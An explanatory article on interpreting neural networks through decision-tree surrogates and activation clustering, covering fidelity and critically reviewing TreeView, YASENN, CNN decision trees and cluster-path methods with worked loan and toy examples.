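# Explaining a neural network by dividing its feature space into a tree, and what the fidelity of such an explanation means

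## What does it mean to explain a network with a tree?

A neural network learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label. Networks often predict well, but each output comes from a long chain of arithmetic on thousands or billions of learned numbers. Engineers call such a model a black box because they can see its outputs but cannot read the reasons for them directly from those numbers. One way to explain a black box is to divide its possible inputs into a modest number of regions and arrange those regions as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow from top to bottom.

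Researchers were extracting readable rules from neural networks before deep learning. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first method to 1988. Most trees used to explain a network divide up its inputs. *TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) proposed dividing up the network's internal activity instead.

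### What happens inside a classifier

A classifier is a model that outputs one label from a fixed list. For example, a bank might use a network that takes an applicant's yearly income and total debt, both in thousands, and outputs "approve" or "refuse".

The network consists of layers of small processing units. An input layer receives the two attributes, one or more hidden layers transform them, and an output layer produces the label. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up with a learned constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose one hidden unit in the bank's network uses ReLU, and its sum is income minus twice the debt minus 10. For an applicant with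 an income of 50 and a debt of 10, the sum is 20, so the activation is also 20. If the income is 30 and the debt is 15, the sum is −10 and the activation is 0.

Thiagarajan and colleagues split this process into two stages. A map *h* turns the input *x* into a list of activations, which they call the representation, and a map *g* turns the representation into a label, so that the network's output is *g*(*h*(*x*)). Each stage has its own geometry. The input space has one axis per attribute, and every applicant is a point in a plane of income against debt. The representation space has one axis per hidden unit. The network in the *TreeView* demonstration takes 19 attributes and has 64 units in its last hidden layer, so each example is a point in a 19-dimensional input space and also a point in a 64-dimensional representation space. (Every hidden layer has a representation space of its own, and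 an analyst has to choose which one to look at.)

Points that lie far apart in one space can lie close together in the other. An applicant with an income of 90 and a debt of 30 is quite unlike one with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, yet the hidden unit above gives both an activation of 20. This makes the representation space attractive to someone who wants to know how a network groups its inputs. Its serious drawback is that its axes, unlike income and debt, don't have names that people understand.

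The phrase "feature space" has two meanings in this literature. In *TreeView* it means the space of hidden activations. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, use it for the space of input attributes, as most writing on decision trees does. Two methods that both "partition the feature space" may therefore divide different spaces. Calling the first "representation space" and the second "input space" avoids the ambiguity.

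### A tree is a way of cutting up a space

Here is a small decision tree for the loan example:

```
income ≤ 30:      refuse
income > 30:
    debt ≤ 10:    approve
    debt > 10:    refuse
```

If income is plotted on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, the top test is a vertical line at an income of 30. The tree labels the whole region to the left of this line "refuse". The test on debt is a horizontal line at 10 that crosses only the region to the right. The two lines divide the plane into three rectangles, which form a partition, meaning that every possible applicant falls into exactly one of them. Each rectangle corresponds to a leaf of the tree and has a single label.

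The path from the top of the tree to a leaf gives a rule, such as "if income is above 30 and debt is at most 10, approve". *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) treats the rule along an input's path as the explanation of the tree's output for that input. Two of the three leaves are labelled "refuse". An applicant with an income of 25 reaches one of them, and an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 40 reaches the other. Much of a tree's value as an explanation comes from separating cases that get the same output by different rules.

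A tree gives the same output for every input in a leaf. If each test compares one attribute with one threshold, the boundaries between leaves are all parallel to the axes, so the tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of small rectangles. The hidden unit above has a slanted boundary because it switches on when income exceeds twice the debt plus 10.

### How an algorithm grows one

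Software grows a tree from labelled examples by searching for cuts that leave each side as uniform as possible. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used Python library, gives the usual measure of how mixed a region is, the Gini impurity:

$$H = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the region's examples that have label *k*. The value is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the region, with replacement, have different labels. It is zero when all the examples have the same label.

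Say the bank has ten labelled applications, four "approve" and six "refuse". The impurity of the whole set is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A cut at an income of 30 puts four refusals on the left (impurity 0) and leaves four approvals and two refusals on the right (impurity 0.44). The average of the two impurities, weighted by the number of examples on each side, is 0.27. Suppose a cut at a debt of 10 would leave four approvals and three refusals on one side and three refusals on the other, for an average of 0.34. The income cut has the lower average, so the algorithm makes it and then starts again inside each new region. On the right, a cut at a debt of 10 now separates approvals from refusals completely, and growth stops. In practice, growth also stops when the tree reaches a depth limit or a region holds fewer examples than a minimum, both of which the analyst sets.

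This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best cut available at each step and never revisits an earlier one, so it can miss a good tree. Suppose the right label is "approve" when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition on its own lowers the impurity, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing either as its first cut, although a tree that tests one and then the other would be perfect. Programmers accept the risk because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The loss is often modest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites several studies in which globally optimal trees beat greedy ones by a few percentage points of accuracy on new data.

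### Clusters and forests

Clustering groups points by how near they are to one another. Unlike growing a tree, it needs no labels, so it is a natural tool for hidden activations, which are unlabelled. The standard method is k-means, which scikit-learn's *Clustering* describes in three steps. First, once the analyst has fixed the number of clusters, *k*, the algorithm picks *k* starting centres, in the simplest version by choosing *k* of the data points. Second, it assigns every point to its nearest centre. Third, it moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving much.

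K-means again produces a partition, since each point in the space belongs to its nearest centre. But the analyst has to choose *k*, and the final clusters depend on where the centres started, so practitioners usually run the algorithm several times. K-means also handles long, thin clusters badly, and distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions, which is a concern for hidden layers with hundreds or thousands of units. Each cluster comes with a number and a centre rather than a rule like a leaf's, so someone still has to work out what its members have in common.

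A random forest is a large collection of trees, and it outputs the label that the most trees vote for. In the version that Breiman tested most in *Random Forests* (2001), the algorithm grows each tree on a random draw from the training examples and considers only a small random group of attributes at each cut, so the trees make different mistakes. On an image data set of 2,310 examples with 19 attributes and seven classes, the individual trees erred on 6.4% of examples that they had not been grown on, and the forest on 2.1%. A person can follow one small tree but not the votes of a hundred big ones, and Breiman already described the forest as a "black box". Forests therefore serve as accurate components of some explanation methods, and are also opaque models that need explaining.

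### Surrogates and fidelity

A tree that explains a network is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box and that people can study in its place. The simplest way to build one, as *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes, is to run the black box on a set of inputs, record its outputs, and grow a tree as usual, but with those outputs as the labels instead of the true outcomes. If the bank's network refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the tree should learn to refuse that applicant too, because it is meant to reproduce the network, including its mistakes.

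A global surrogate is meant to hold for all inputs, a local one only near a single input. The best-known local method, LIME, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. A simple model that fails over the whole input space may do well in a small part of it. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that attributes that matter near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. Herbinger and colleagues observe that building a general picture from local explanations is also impractical, because an analyst would have to produce and compare a great many of them. If a global tree imitates the model well, it offers both views, because the whole tree describes the model and each path describes one decision.

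Fidelity measures how well the surrogate imitates the network. In its simplest form, it is the share of inputs on which the two give the same label. If the loan tree and the bank's network agree on 184 of 200 new applications, the tree's fidelity on those applications is 92%. The figure depends partly on which inputs are counted. Fidelity does not depend on the true outcomes, so it can differ considerably from accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model's label is correct. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* reports an experiment on heart-disease data in which the extracted trees agreed with their networks on 94.1% of test examples and with the true diagnosis on 81.8%. The networks themselves were right 84.5% of the time.

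### From the inside or from the outside

Such a tree can be built from the network's input-output behavior or from its individual units, and specialists have had names for these two approaches since the 1990s. In their review, El Mekkaoui and colleagues call a method pedagogical if it treats the network as a black box and fits rules to pairs of inputs and outputs. A decompositional method derives rules for individual hidden and output units, then combines them into rules that link inputs to outputs. They class mixtures of the two as eclectic. These methods produce rules that link inputs to outputs directly but draw on an examination of the units.

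Working from outside has practical advantages. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, only queries the network, so, as they note, it could also extract trees from other opaque models. An auditor who can run a company's model but not open it has no other option. The resulting tree also tests named attributes, such as income and debt. The weakness is that the tree reflects the network's computation only through its outputs, and Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that two models can make very similar predictions using quite different decision structures.

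A method that works from inside the network, as *TreeView* does, starts from the network's own activations, so its regions have at least some connection to how the network sorts its inputs. Such a method requires full access to the network and works only on models with hidden layers. The axes of the activation space also have no names, so the method needs a further step to link each region to attributes a person can recognise.

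## How does TreeView turn hidden activations into a tree?

TreeView gives each input a short list of labels that summarises its activations in one hidden layer, then grows a decision tree on those lists. It also trains a random forest for each entry in the list, to connect the labels to attributes that people recognise. Thiagarajan and colleagues presented the method in December 2016 at a workshop on interpretable machine learning in Barcelona. They considered only fully connected networks, in which each unit receives numbers from every unit in the previous layer, but thought the method could conceivably be extended to other designs.

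A simple model can express less than a complex one, so an analyst who insists on simplicity may end up with an explanation that is easy to read but misleading. To avoid this, Thiagarajan and colleagues proposed explaining a complex decision by elimination, with each step ruling out some of the possible classes until only one is left.

### From activations to cluster labels

To use TreeView, the analyst picks a hidden layer ℓ with *N*<sub>ℓ</sub> units, runs all *T* training examples through the network, and records each unit's output in a matrix **Y**<sub>ℓ</sub>, with one row per unit and one column per example. TreeView clusters the rows of this matrix and then the columns.

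Clustering the rows sorts the units into *K* groups called factors. A network spreads what it learns over many units, so several often respond to the same aspect of the data. Each factor is meant to group such units together. Thiagarajan and colleagues allow a unit to belong to more than one factor.

TreeView clusters the columns separately within each factor. If factor *i* contains *N<sub>i</sub>* units, each training example is a point in *N<sub>i</sub>* dimensions, and the algorithm sorts the *T* points into *L* clusters. Each example therefore receives *K* cluster labels, one from each factor, and this list is its meta-feature. The lists, placed side by side, form a matrix **M** with *K* rows and *T* columns.

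With four factors and three clusters in each, TreeView compresses an example's activations into one of only 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 possible meta-features. A tree grown on these meta-features must give the same prediction to any two examples that share one, however much their activations differ.

Here is a toy network with four hidden units and three classes, A, B and C. The table gives the activations for six training examples.

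| Example | Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | A | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 6 | C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Units 1 and 2 are high for class A and close to zero otherwise, so they form factor 1. Units 3 and 4 do the same for class B and form factor 2. (Thiagarajan and colleagues group units that have a "similar distribution of activations" across the training set. Read literally, that would put all four units together, since each has two values near 2 and four near 0. They presumably meant units that are high on the same examples, because only that reading fits their reason for grouping units at all.)

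With *L* = 2, each factor sorts the examples into a "high" cluster and a "low" one. The meta-feature is (high, low) for class A, (low, high) for B and (low, low) for C. The usual greedy procedure then produces this tree:

```
factor 1 high:        A
factor 1 low:
    factor 2 high:    B
    factor 2 low:     C
```

Two tests are enough to identify every class. No training example has the meta-feature (high, high). The tree would output A for a new input with this meta-feature, because it does not test factor 2 when factor 1 is high.

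### From cluster labels back to inputs

A test such as "factor 1 is high" means nothing to someone who knows about loans or photographs, so for each factor TreeView trains a random forest, *P<sub>i</sub>*, that predicts the cluster label from the original attributes. The forest also ranks the attributes by how much its predictions depend on them. If the forest for factor 1 relied mostly on how green a patch of an image is, the analyst might guess that factor 1 relates to vegetation.

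TreeView also uses the forests when it explains a new example, taking the meta-feature from their output instead of from the network's activations. The example's attributes go into *K* forests, the forests output *K* labels, and the tree maps those labels to a class. The network shaped the clusters when the analyst built the surrogate, but it isn't used to explain the new example. An analyst could also run the example through the network and look up which cluster its activations fall into, but the published procedure doesn't include this step.

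The display is a grid with one column for each class and one row for each factor on the path through the tree. Each row marks the classes that its factor rejects. For an input from class B in the toy network, the low value of factor 1 rejects A and the high value of factor 2 rejects C, which leaves only B.

Thiagarajan and colleagues count a class as rejected when the activations in a factor "clearly" discriminate between it and the true class, but they set no threshold for "clearly". They also assume the analyst knows the true class. That assumption is reasonable for an engineer reviewing old cases with recorded answers, but a bank officer with a new applicant doesn't have the answer yet. The officer could use the class the network predicts instead, and the display would then show how the surrogate separates that class from the others.

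### One wrong turn

Suppose a new input belongs to class A. Units 1 and 2 are high, and the network correctly outputs A. But the forest for factor 1 wrongly predicts "low". The tree moves on to factor 2, whose forest correctly predicts "low", so the tree outputs C. The display shows A being ruled out and then B, although the network never ruled out A.

The correct prediction at the second test cannot repair the mistake at the first. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) describes the same weakness in systems that choose a broad category and then a label within it, because a wrong category excludes the right label. Mistakes at tests off the path do not change the output. If the forest for factor 2 had been the only one to fail on this input, the tree would still have output A.

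Longer paths leave more room for error. If each of three cluster predictors is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

$$0.97^3 \approx 0.913$$

or about 91%. For ten predictors it is about 74%. These figures concern the path, and the final label can still be right by luck if the wrong path ends at another leaf with the same label.

The assumption of independence matters more as the path grows. If all the predictors failed on the same inputs, the path would be right 97% of the time at any length, but if no two failed on the same input, it would be right 91% of the time with three predictors and 70% with ten. TreeView's forests all use the same attributes, so several may well fail together on an unusual input, and the path is probably right more often than it would be if errors were independent.

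Researchers have measured this kind of decline in other systems that decide in stages. *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports on a model that assigns customs codes to goods by descending through three levels of categories. On the easier of two data sets, its accuracy was 96.95% at the top level, 95.31% at the second and 90.44% at the third. On the harder one, it was 84.77%, 72.97% and 58.29%. Accumulated mistakes explain only part of the decline. On the harder set, dividing each figure by the one before it suggests that the model got about 86% of second-level choices and 80% of third-level choices right when its earlier choices were right. The choices themselves therefore also seem to have become harder further down.

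TreeView could reduce the problem by using the forests' vote shares. Suppose 45% of the trees in the first forest vote "high" and 55% vote "low", while in the second forest 40% vote "high" and 60% vote "low". TreeView passes on only the winning labels, so the tree outputs C. If the vote shares are treated as independent probabilities, class A gets 0.45, class B gets 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 and class C gets 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, so the best choice is A. Joy calls this marginalisation, and it doesn't always give a better answer. On 1,000 requests with 150 possible intents in ten domains, Joy compared choosing an intent directly with weighting the intents by their domains. Weighting lowered the accuracy of one system, Jev, by 22.9 percentage points and raised that of another, Laya, by 21.3.

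A tree makes an error easy to locate if someone can check each test. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tree that selects a robot's next action by testing named concepts estimated from a camera image, such as whether a door is open. They could trace a mistaken choice to particular concept values and correct it by changing a value, without retraining. Someone using TreeView could similarly compare each predicted cluster label with the cluster that the network's actual activations fall into. Thiagarajan and colleagues report no such comparison, so the error rates of their cluster predictors are unknown.

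### The one demonstration

Thiagarajan and colleagues tried TreeView on a single data set, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Image Segmentation* (1990). It contains 2,310 patches, each three pixels by three, from seven outdoor photographs. Each patch has 19 attributes, including its position in the photograph, the contrast between neighbouring pixels and the average amount of red, green and blue. The task is to assign each patch to one of seven classes, such as grass, sky or cement.

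The network had three hidden layers with 128, 64 and 64 units. During training, dropout switched off a random tenth of the units in each hidden layer at every step, a standard way to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Thiagarajan and colleagues report 96% accuracy for the network and 94% for the surrogate, which consists of the forests and the tree.

The TreeView paper then traces two patches, one of which the network classified correctly. In the display for that patch, the factor at the top of the tree rejects grass, path, sky and window at once, but rejecting cement takes three more factors. The network misclassified the other patch, whose true class was window, and the factors failed to separate window clearly from foliage. This finding is helpful because it directs an engineer to a particular pair of classes, but two patches are too few to show how often the display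 locates the source of an error.

Thiagarajan and colleagues do not state how they divided the data, which also makes the accuracies hard to interpret. Delve's *The Image-seg dataset* (1996), a copy of the original notes from an archive at the University of Toronto, gives a split of 210 training examples and 2,100 test examples. With that split, a gap of two percentage points is 42 patches. If Thiagarajan and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the data for testing, it is about nine. And because all the patches come from the same seven photographs, a random split puts patches from every photograph on both sides, so the accuracies are weak evidence of performance on new photographs.

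TreeView's surrogate might have reached 94% with almost any clusters that lined up with the classes, because it uses random forests to process its inputs, and forests evidently handle this data set well. Breiman's random forests, which predicted the class directly from the attributes, made fewer errors on it than TreeView's network did. A useful control would have been to cluster the examples by their 19 attributes, without using the network, and build the same kind of surrogate on those clusters. If that surrogate did equally well, the 94% would be poor evidence that TreeView's surrogate had captured anything particular to the network.

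The text also gives no values for *K* or *L* and does not name the clustering algorithm or the hidden layer that supplied the activations, so anyone who wants to repeat the work has to guess. By contrast, *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes a later method that clusters activations, and specifies both the algorithm and the rule for choosing the number of clusters.

Thiagarajan and colleagues describe the tree as a surrogate for the network but don't state whether they fitted it to the true classes or to the network's outputs. This is the most important omission, because a tree fitted to the true classes is a new classifier that uses clusters from the network. It wouldn't be trained to reproduce the network's mistakes, such as classifying a window as foliage. They also don't report how often the surrogate and the network agree, and this can't be calculated from the accuracies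 of the two.

### Has it avoided the trade-off?

Thiagarajan and colleagues claim that their surrogate "does not compromise accuracy for simplicity" and cite the accuracies of the surrogate and the network as evidence. But the surrogate is modestly less accurate, making about six errors per hundred cases compared with the network's four. The network's own accuracy is unchanged, as it would be with any surrogate, because building one does not alter the network.

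The claim is weaker on simplicity. In the loan tree, the test "income ≤ 30" needs no further explanation. In TreeView, a test on a factor's cluster label doesn't show which inputs satisfy it. To find out, the analyst has to use a random forest, which is itself a black box. The simulations in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, 2026) used forests of 500 trees each. At that size, a path through four factors, like the one for the correctly classified patch, would depend on 2,000 trees. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) proposes clustering a forest's trees so that people do not have to study them one by one. Doing this for TreeView would add a second round of clustering to the explanation.

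TreeView offers a ranking of attributes as an alternative to reading the forests. But Kronziel and colleagues point out that such rankings miss interactions between attributes and don't reflect the paths inside the trees. For example, if a factor is high when a patch is either dark and red or bright and green, the ranking will list brightness and colour but not the rule that combines them.

Ten of the 19 attributes in the image data are calculated from the same red, green and blue values. "Excess red", for instance, is three times the difference between average red and average intensity. When attributes overlap like this, a forest can use one in place of another, so their order in the ranking may be partly an accident of training. One attribute, the number of pixels in the patch, is always nine, so it can't distinguish one patch from another.

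Replacing each forest with a single small tree would let a person read the whole surrogate, from the attributes to the class, but would make it less accurate. Breiman found error rates of 2.1% for forests and 6.4% for single trees on this data set. If the cluster predictors had the same error rates and erred independently, three forests would all be right 94% of the time, and three trees only 82%. TreeView was supposed to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but the models that predict the clusters still involve it.

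## How have later methods divided up a network's activations?

TreeView clusters the activations of a single hidden layer by how close together they are, whether or not the differences between them affect the output. *YASENN* ("Yet Another System Explaining Neural Networks"; Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) instead divides the activations of every layer except the output layer, and uses the network's output to decide where to divide them.

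### One small tree per layer

YASENN takes a trained network and a set of inputs, and gives each input a code. To obtain the codes, Zharov and colleagues grow one small decision tree for each layer. Together the trees predict the network's logits, the raw scores it computes before converting them into probabilities. The first tree tests the input attributes and predicts the logits. The second tests the activations of the first hidden layer and predicts the first tree's error. This process, called gradient boosting, continues up to the last hidden layer.

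Suppose the bank's network has one logit, which is positive for "approve", and four applicants have logits of 6, 2, −3 and −5. A first tree with one cut on income puts the first two applicants on one side and the last two on the other, and predicts the average logit of each side, 4 and −4. The remaining errors are 2, −2, 1 and −1. A second tree, with one cut on the activation of a hidden unit, separates the first and third applicants from the other two and predicts the average error of each side, 1.5 and −1.5. The two trees' predictions sum to 5.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −5.5, each half a point from the network's logit.

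An input's code lists the leaf it reaches in each tree. The first applicant reaches the high leaf in both trees, so its code is (high, high). The second applicant's code is (high, low), although the network approves both. For a new applicant, the analyst runs the network and passes the resulting activations through the trees. TreeView's published procedure instead uses random forests to predict the cluster labels.

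Zharov and colleagues warn that a single tree grown on all the layers together might test only the last ones. Activations near the output predict the logits much better than activations near the input, because most of the network's computation is complete by that point, so a greedy algorithm would favour the later activations. Independent trees would avoid this, but several might learn the same thing. Fitting each tree to the error left by the previous trees gives it something new to predict.

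Like a TreeView cluster label, a code means little to a loan officer, so YASENN uses a second model, the inspector, to describe it. The inspector learns to distinguish inputs that have the code from other inputs, using attributes that people understand. It can be a small decision tree or a logistic regression, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. The attributes can differ from the network's own inputs. For an image network, they could be segments of the picture instead of pixels.

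The most informative experiment used a network that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative from the words they contain. The network had two hidden layers, so there were three trees. Zharov and colleagues kept the trees small, with 2, 2 and 4 leaves, which allows 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 codes. All 16 occurred among the 25,000 training reviews.

They then chose two codes for which the trees predicted a positive review with near certainty, each shared by more than 1,000 reviews. The trees and the network gave the same label to 100% of the training reviews with the first code and 94% of those with the second. There are no figures for the other 14 codes or for new reviews, so the overall fidelity is unknown.

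Zharov and colleagues described each code with a logistic regression. The absence of the word "bad" was the most important sign of both codes. The next most important signs were the presence of positive words for the first code and the absence of negative words for the second. They conclude that the network's decisions on reviews with the second code may deserve less trust, since a review can avoid negative words without being favourable.

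This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Each regression compared the reviews that had one code with all the others, about half of which were negative, so the absence of negative words would help to pick out almost any group of positive reviews. Comparing the two codes with each other would have been a stronger test. The regressions also show only which words accompany a code. Learning whether the network uses those words would require adding or removing them and running the network again.

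YASENN becomes unwieldy as networks get deeper, because the number of possible codes is the product of the trees' leaf counts. Ten trees with four leaves each allow 4<sup>10</sup> codes, or about a million. Most would never occur, but Zharov and colleagues list this growth and the choice of tree settings as the method's two limitations. They advise analysts to withhold explanations for codes that few training examples share.

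A single code can also cover several disconnected regions of the input space. Zharov and colleagues saw this in a network that classified points in a plane, where they could colour each code's region. If a code combines two unrelated groups of applicants, one logistic regression will probably describe them badly, because it has only one straight boundary.

### A tree that groups explanations

Another way to make regions readable is to name the hidden units before grouping anything. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* for convolutional networks, which process images with filters. Each filter compares a pattern with every part of the image and outputs a map of how well the pattern matches at each position.

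An ordinary filter may respond to a mixture of object parts and textures. Zhang and colleagues therefore altered the network's last convolutional layers and retrained it with a penalty that pushes each filter's activation map towards either a single peak or none. The penalty favours filters that respond to parts, because a bird has only one head, whereas a texture such as plumage covers much of its body. The training needs no part labels. Afterwards, the analyst looks at the image regions that activate each filter and labels the filter with a part, such as "head" or "feet".

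The next step uses the fact that the remaining layers of a ReLU network behave like a linear formula near any given image. For each image, Zhang and colleagues approximate the network's score for a category as

$$y \approx \sum_d g_d x_d + b$$

Here *x<sub>d</sub>* is the strength of filter *d*'s response, *g<sub>d</sub>* is the filter's weight for this image, and *b* is a constant. The product *g<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>* is the filter's contribution to the score. The weights vary because different images switch on different units. The head filters might have the largest weights for a standing bird, and the wing filters for a flying one.

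The algorithm builds its tree from the bottom up. Each training image of the category starts as a leaf with its own list of weights. The algorithm then merges two groups at a time. It chooses mergers that reduce the number of groups without losing much of the ability to distinguish the category from other images. Each merged group gets a common list of weights, restricted to the filters that matter most. Merging stops when it no longer helps, which leaves a few general patterns at the top and single images at the bottom. (*REALM* (2026) similarly merges many small regions in which a ReLU network is linear into a few larger ones, each with a simple model.)

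To explain a prediction, the analyst computes the image's weights from the network and goes down the tree, taking the branch with the most similar weights at each step. The tree has no yes-no tests, and it can't be used to place an image without the network. It also groups images by the weights the network gives their parts, so two images that show the same parts can end up on different branches.

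The results for one network, VGG-16, on photographs of birds show what a short explanation costs. The network was right 96.5% of the time.

| Level of the tree | Groups | Accuracy of the tree | Match with filter contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 5 | 91.5% | 0.21 |
| 5th | 32 | 92.2% | 0.26 |
| 10th | 64 | 88.3% | 0.28 |
| 50th | 230 | 88.6% | 0.33 |
| 100th | 430 | 88.9% | 0.37 |
| Leaves | one per training image | 85.3% | 1.00 |

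The last column compares each filter's contribution according to the tree with its contribution according to the image's own formula. It divides the smaller by the larger, so 1 is a perfect match. Five groups are few enough to study and give the right label fairly often, but they match the filter contributions poorly, and even 430 groups reach only 0.37. For other networks and image sets, the match at the second level was between 0.22 and 0.47. The leaves match perfectly because each one is a single image's formula. Zhang and colleagues explain that the leaves are less accurate because the method looks for patterns shared by images of the category and ignores other images.

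On the same birds, a network called VGG-M was right 96.0% of the time, and the second level of its tree was right 97.2%. To be more accurate than the network, the tree must disagree with it on some images, so its higher accuracy is a good result for a classifier but not evidence of high fidelity.

Zhang and colleagues also intervened in the network, which was not done in the TreeView and YASENN experiments. They deleted the activations of all the filters assigned to one part, measured how much the score changed, and compared the change with the tree's estimate of that part's contribution. For four parts of a bird, the average discrepancy at the second level was between 0.4% and 2.8% of the average score. This is evidence that the estimates are about right on average, but the formula as printed averages signed differences, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel out.

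The method's main drawback is that the analyst must alter and retrain the network, so the explanation describes the retrained network rather than the one already in use. The networks in these experiments also had an easy task, distinguishing one kind of animal from random images. The penalty doesn't work with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer. Many modern networks, including transformers, depend on these connections.

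### Paths through clusters

Cluster paths don't require retraining. They return to k-means but apply it at several layers. İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) had tried this idea on handwritten digits in *PathFinder*, where four sequences of clusters covered 97.3% of the zeros. Kroeger and Bindschaedler added measures of how good the sequences are.

These methods run training images through the network, cluster the activations at each chosen layer separately, and store the cluster centres. They then assign a new image the number of the nearest centre at each layer, and the sequence of numbers, such as 2→5→1, is the image's path. They usually skip the earliest layers, which respond to simple visual features, and include the output scores as the last layer.

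The complexity of a set of paths is the number of paths that are possible. If layer *l* has *K<sub>l</sub>* clusters, this is

$$\Omega = \prod_l K_l$$

A path records which cluster an image falls into at each layer, so three layers with five clusters each allow 125 paths. Weighted purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path. If one path has eight cats and two dogs and another has one cat and nine dogs, the weighted purity is 17/20, or 85%. Path agreement measures how stable a path is. If adding noise to an image changes its path from 2→5→1 to 2→5→3, two of the three labels stay the same, so the agreement is 67%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measure "decision-alignment faithfulness". They train a random forest to predict the network's output from the path alone, and count how often its prediction matches that output.

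One experiment tested whether paths can reveal that a network has learned the wrong thing. The network was trained to distinguish cats from dogs in small photographs, where each cat had a 90% chance of being given a red patch and each dog a 90% chance of being given a blue one. It was right on 96.5% of test images with patches assigned in the same way, but on only 54% when the colours were random, so it had mostly learned to recognise the patches. Three paths accounted for nearly all of the 10,000 images in the analysis.

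| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 4 other colours |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | many colours |

Anyone who looked through the images on the first two paths would notice the patches. But the second and third paths differ only in their last number, which comes from the output scores. Each hidden layer had only two clusters, one for blue patches and one for everything else, including red patches and mixed colours. An analyst who saw only the hidden layers would have missed that the network had also learned to separate red patches from mixed colours.

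Weighted purity was 0.96 with the original colours and 0.54 with random ones, almost the same as the network's accuracy in each case. The two should be close when the path includes the output scores, because the path then nearly determines the predicted class. The fall in accuracy is the best evidence that the network relied on colour, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler could have found it without any paths. They also knew what to look for because they had planted the patches. A subtler cue would be harder to spot in a grid of images.

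A second experiment used a network that sorts photographs of celebrities into five groups: bald, black hair, blond hair, brown hair and grey hair. The forest predicted the network's output correctly for 78% of images when given the clusters in three hidden layers, 71% when given only five clusters of the output scores, and 81% when given both. Using 10 output clusters raised the figure to 88%, and using 15 raised it to about 90%, the result that Kroeger and Bindschaedler highlight.

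The rise from 81% to 90% is weak evidence about the hidden layers. The network's answer is the class with the highest output score, so finer clusters of those scores come closer to determining the answer. The 78% is a better measure of how much the hidden clusters capture.

These percentages also describe a random forest, whose votes are hard to follow. A lookup table that gives the network's most common output for each path would be easier for a person to use. The table's fidelity would equal the weighted purity calculated with the network's outputs in place of the true classes. Kroeger and Bindschaedler do not report this figure.

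They report 96% path agreement under random noise in their abstract, but the result depends heavily on how much noise they added. With a standard deviation of up to 0.1, agreement was at least 97%. At 0.25 it was 90%, and from 0.5 it was below 40%. The network's predictions were more stable, with 93% unchanged at 0.25 and 73% at 0.5. (Kroeger and Bindschaedler call this second measure accuracy, but it starts at 100% for a network that was right about 87% of the time, so it presumably compares predictions before and after the change.)

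Small shifts and changes of size had a similar effect. In one test they left 92% of predictions unchanged but lowered path agreement to 78%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler treat such drops as an early warning that the network's internal processing is becoming unstable. K-means may also have drawn a boundary that is unimportant to the network, and images near it crossed over after a tiny change in activation. The distances to the cluster centres would help decide between these explanations, but a path doesn't include them.

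The paths did lead to some specific hypotheses. One path contained mostly women with dark blond hair against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the network had labelled blond. Kroeger and Bindschaedler think background and gender probably outweighed hair colour. An engineer could test this by replacing the backgrounds and checking whether the labels change, but Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not.

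Kroeger and Bindschaedler's largest test used a Vision Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. It had been trained to recognise 1,000 classes. They divided the activations of three of its twelve blocks into 20 clusters each, and its output scores into 100. This allows 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred among 150,000 images, or about five images per path. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the images, and an analyst would have to study the 1,000 most common to account for 47%.

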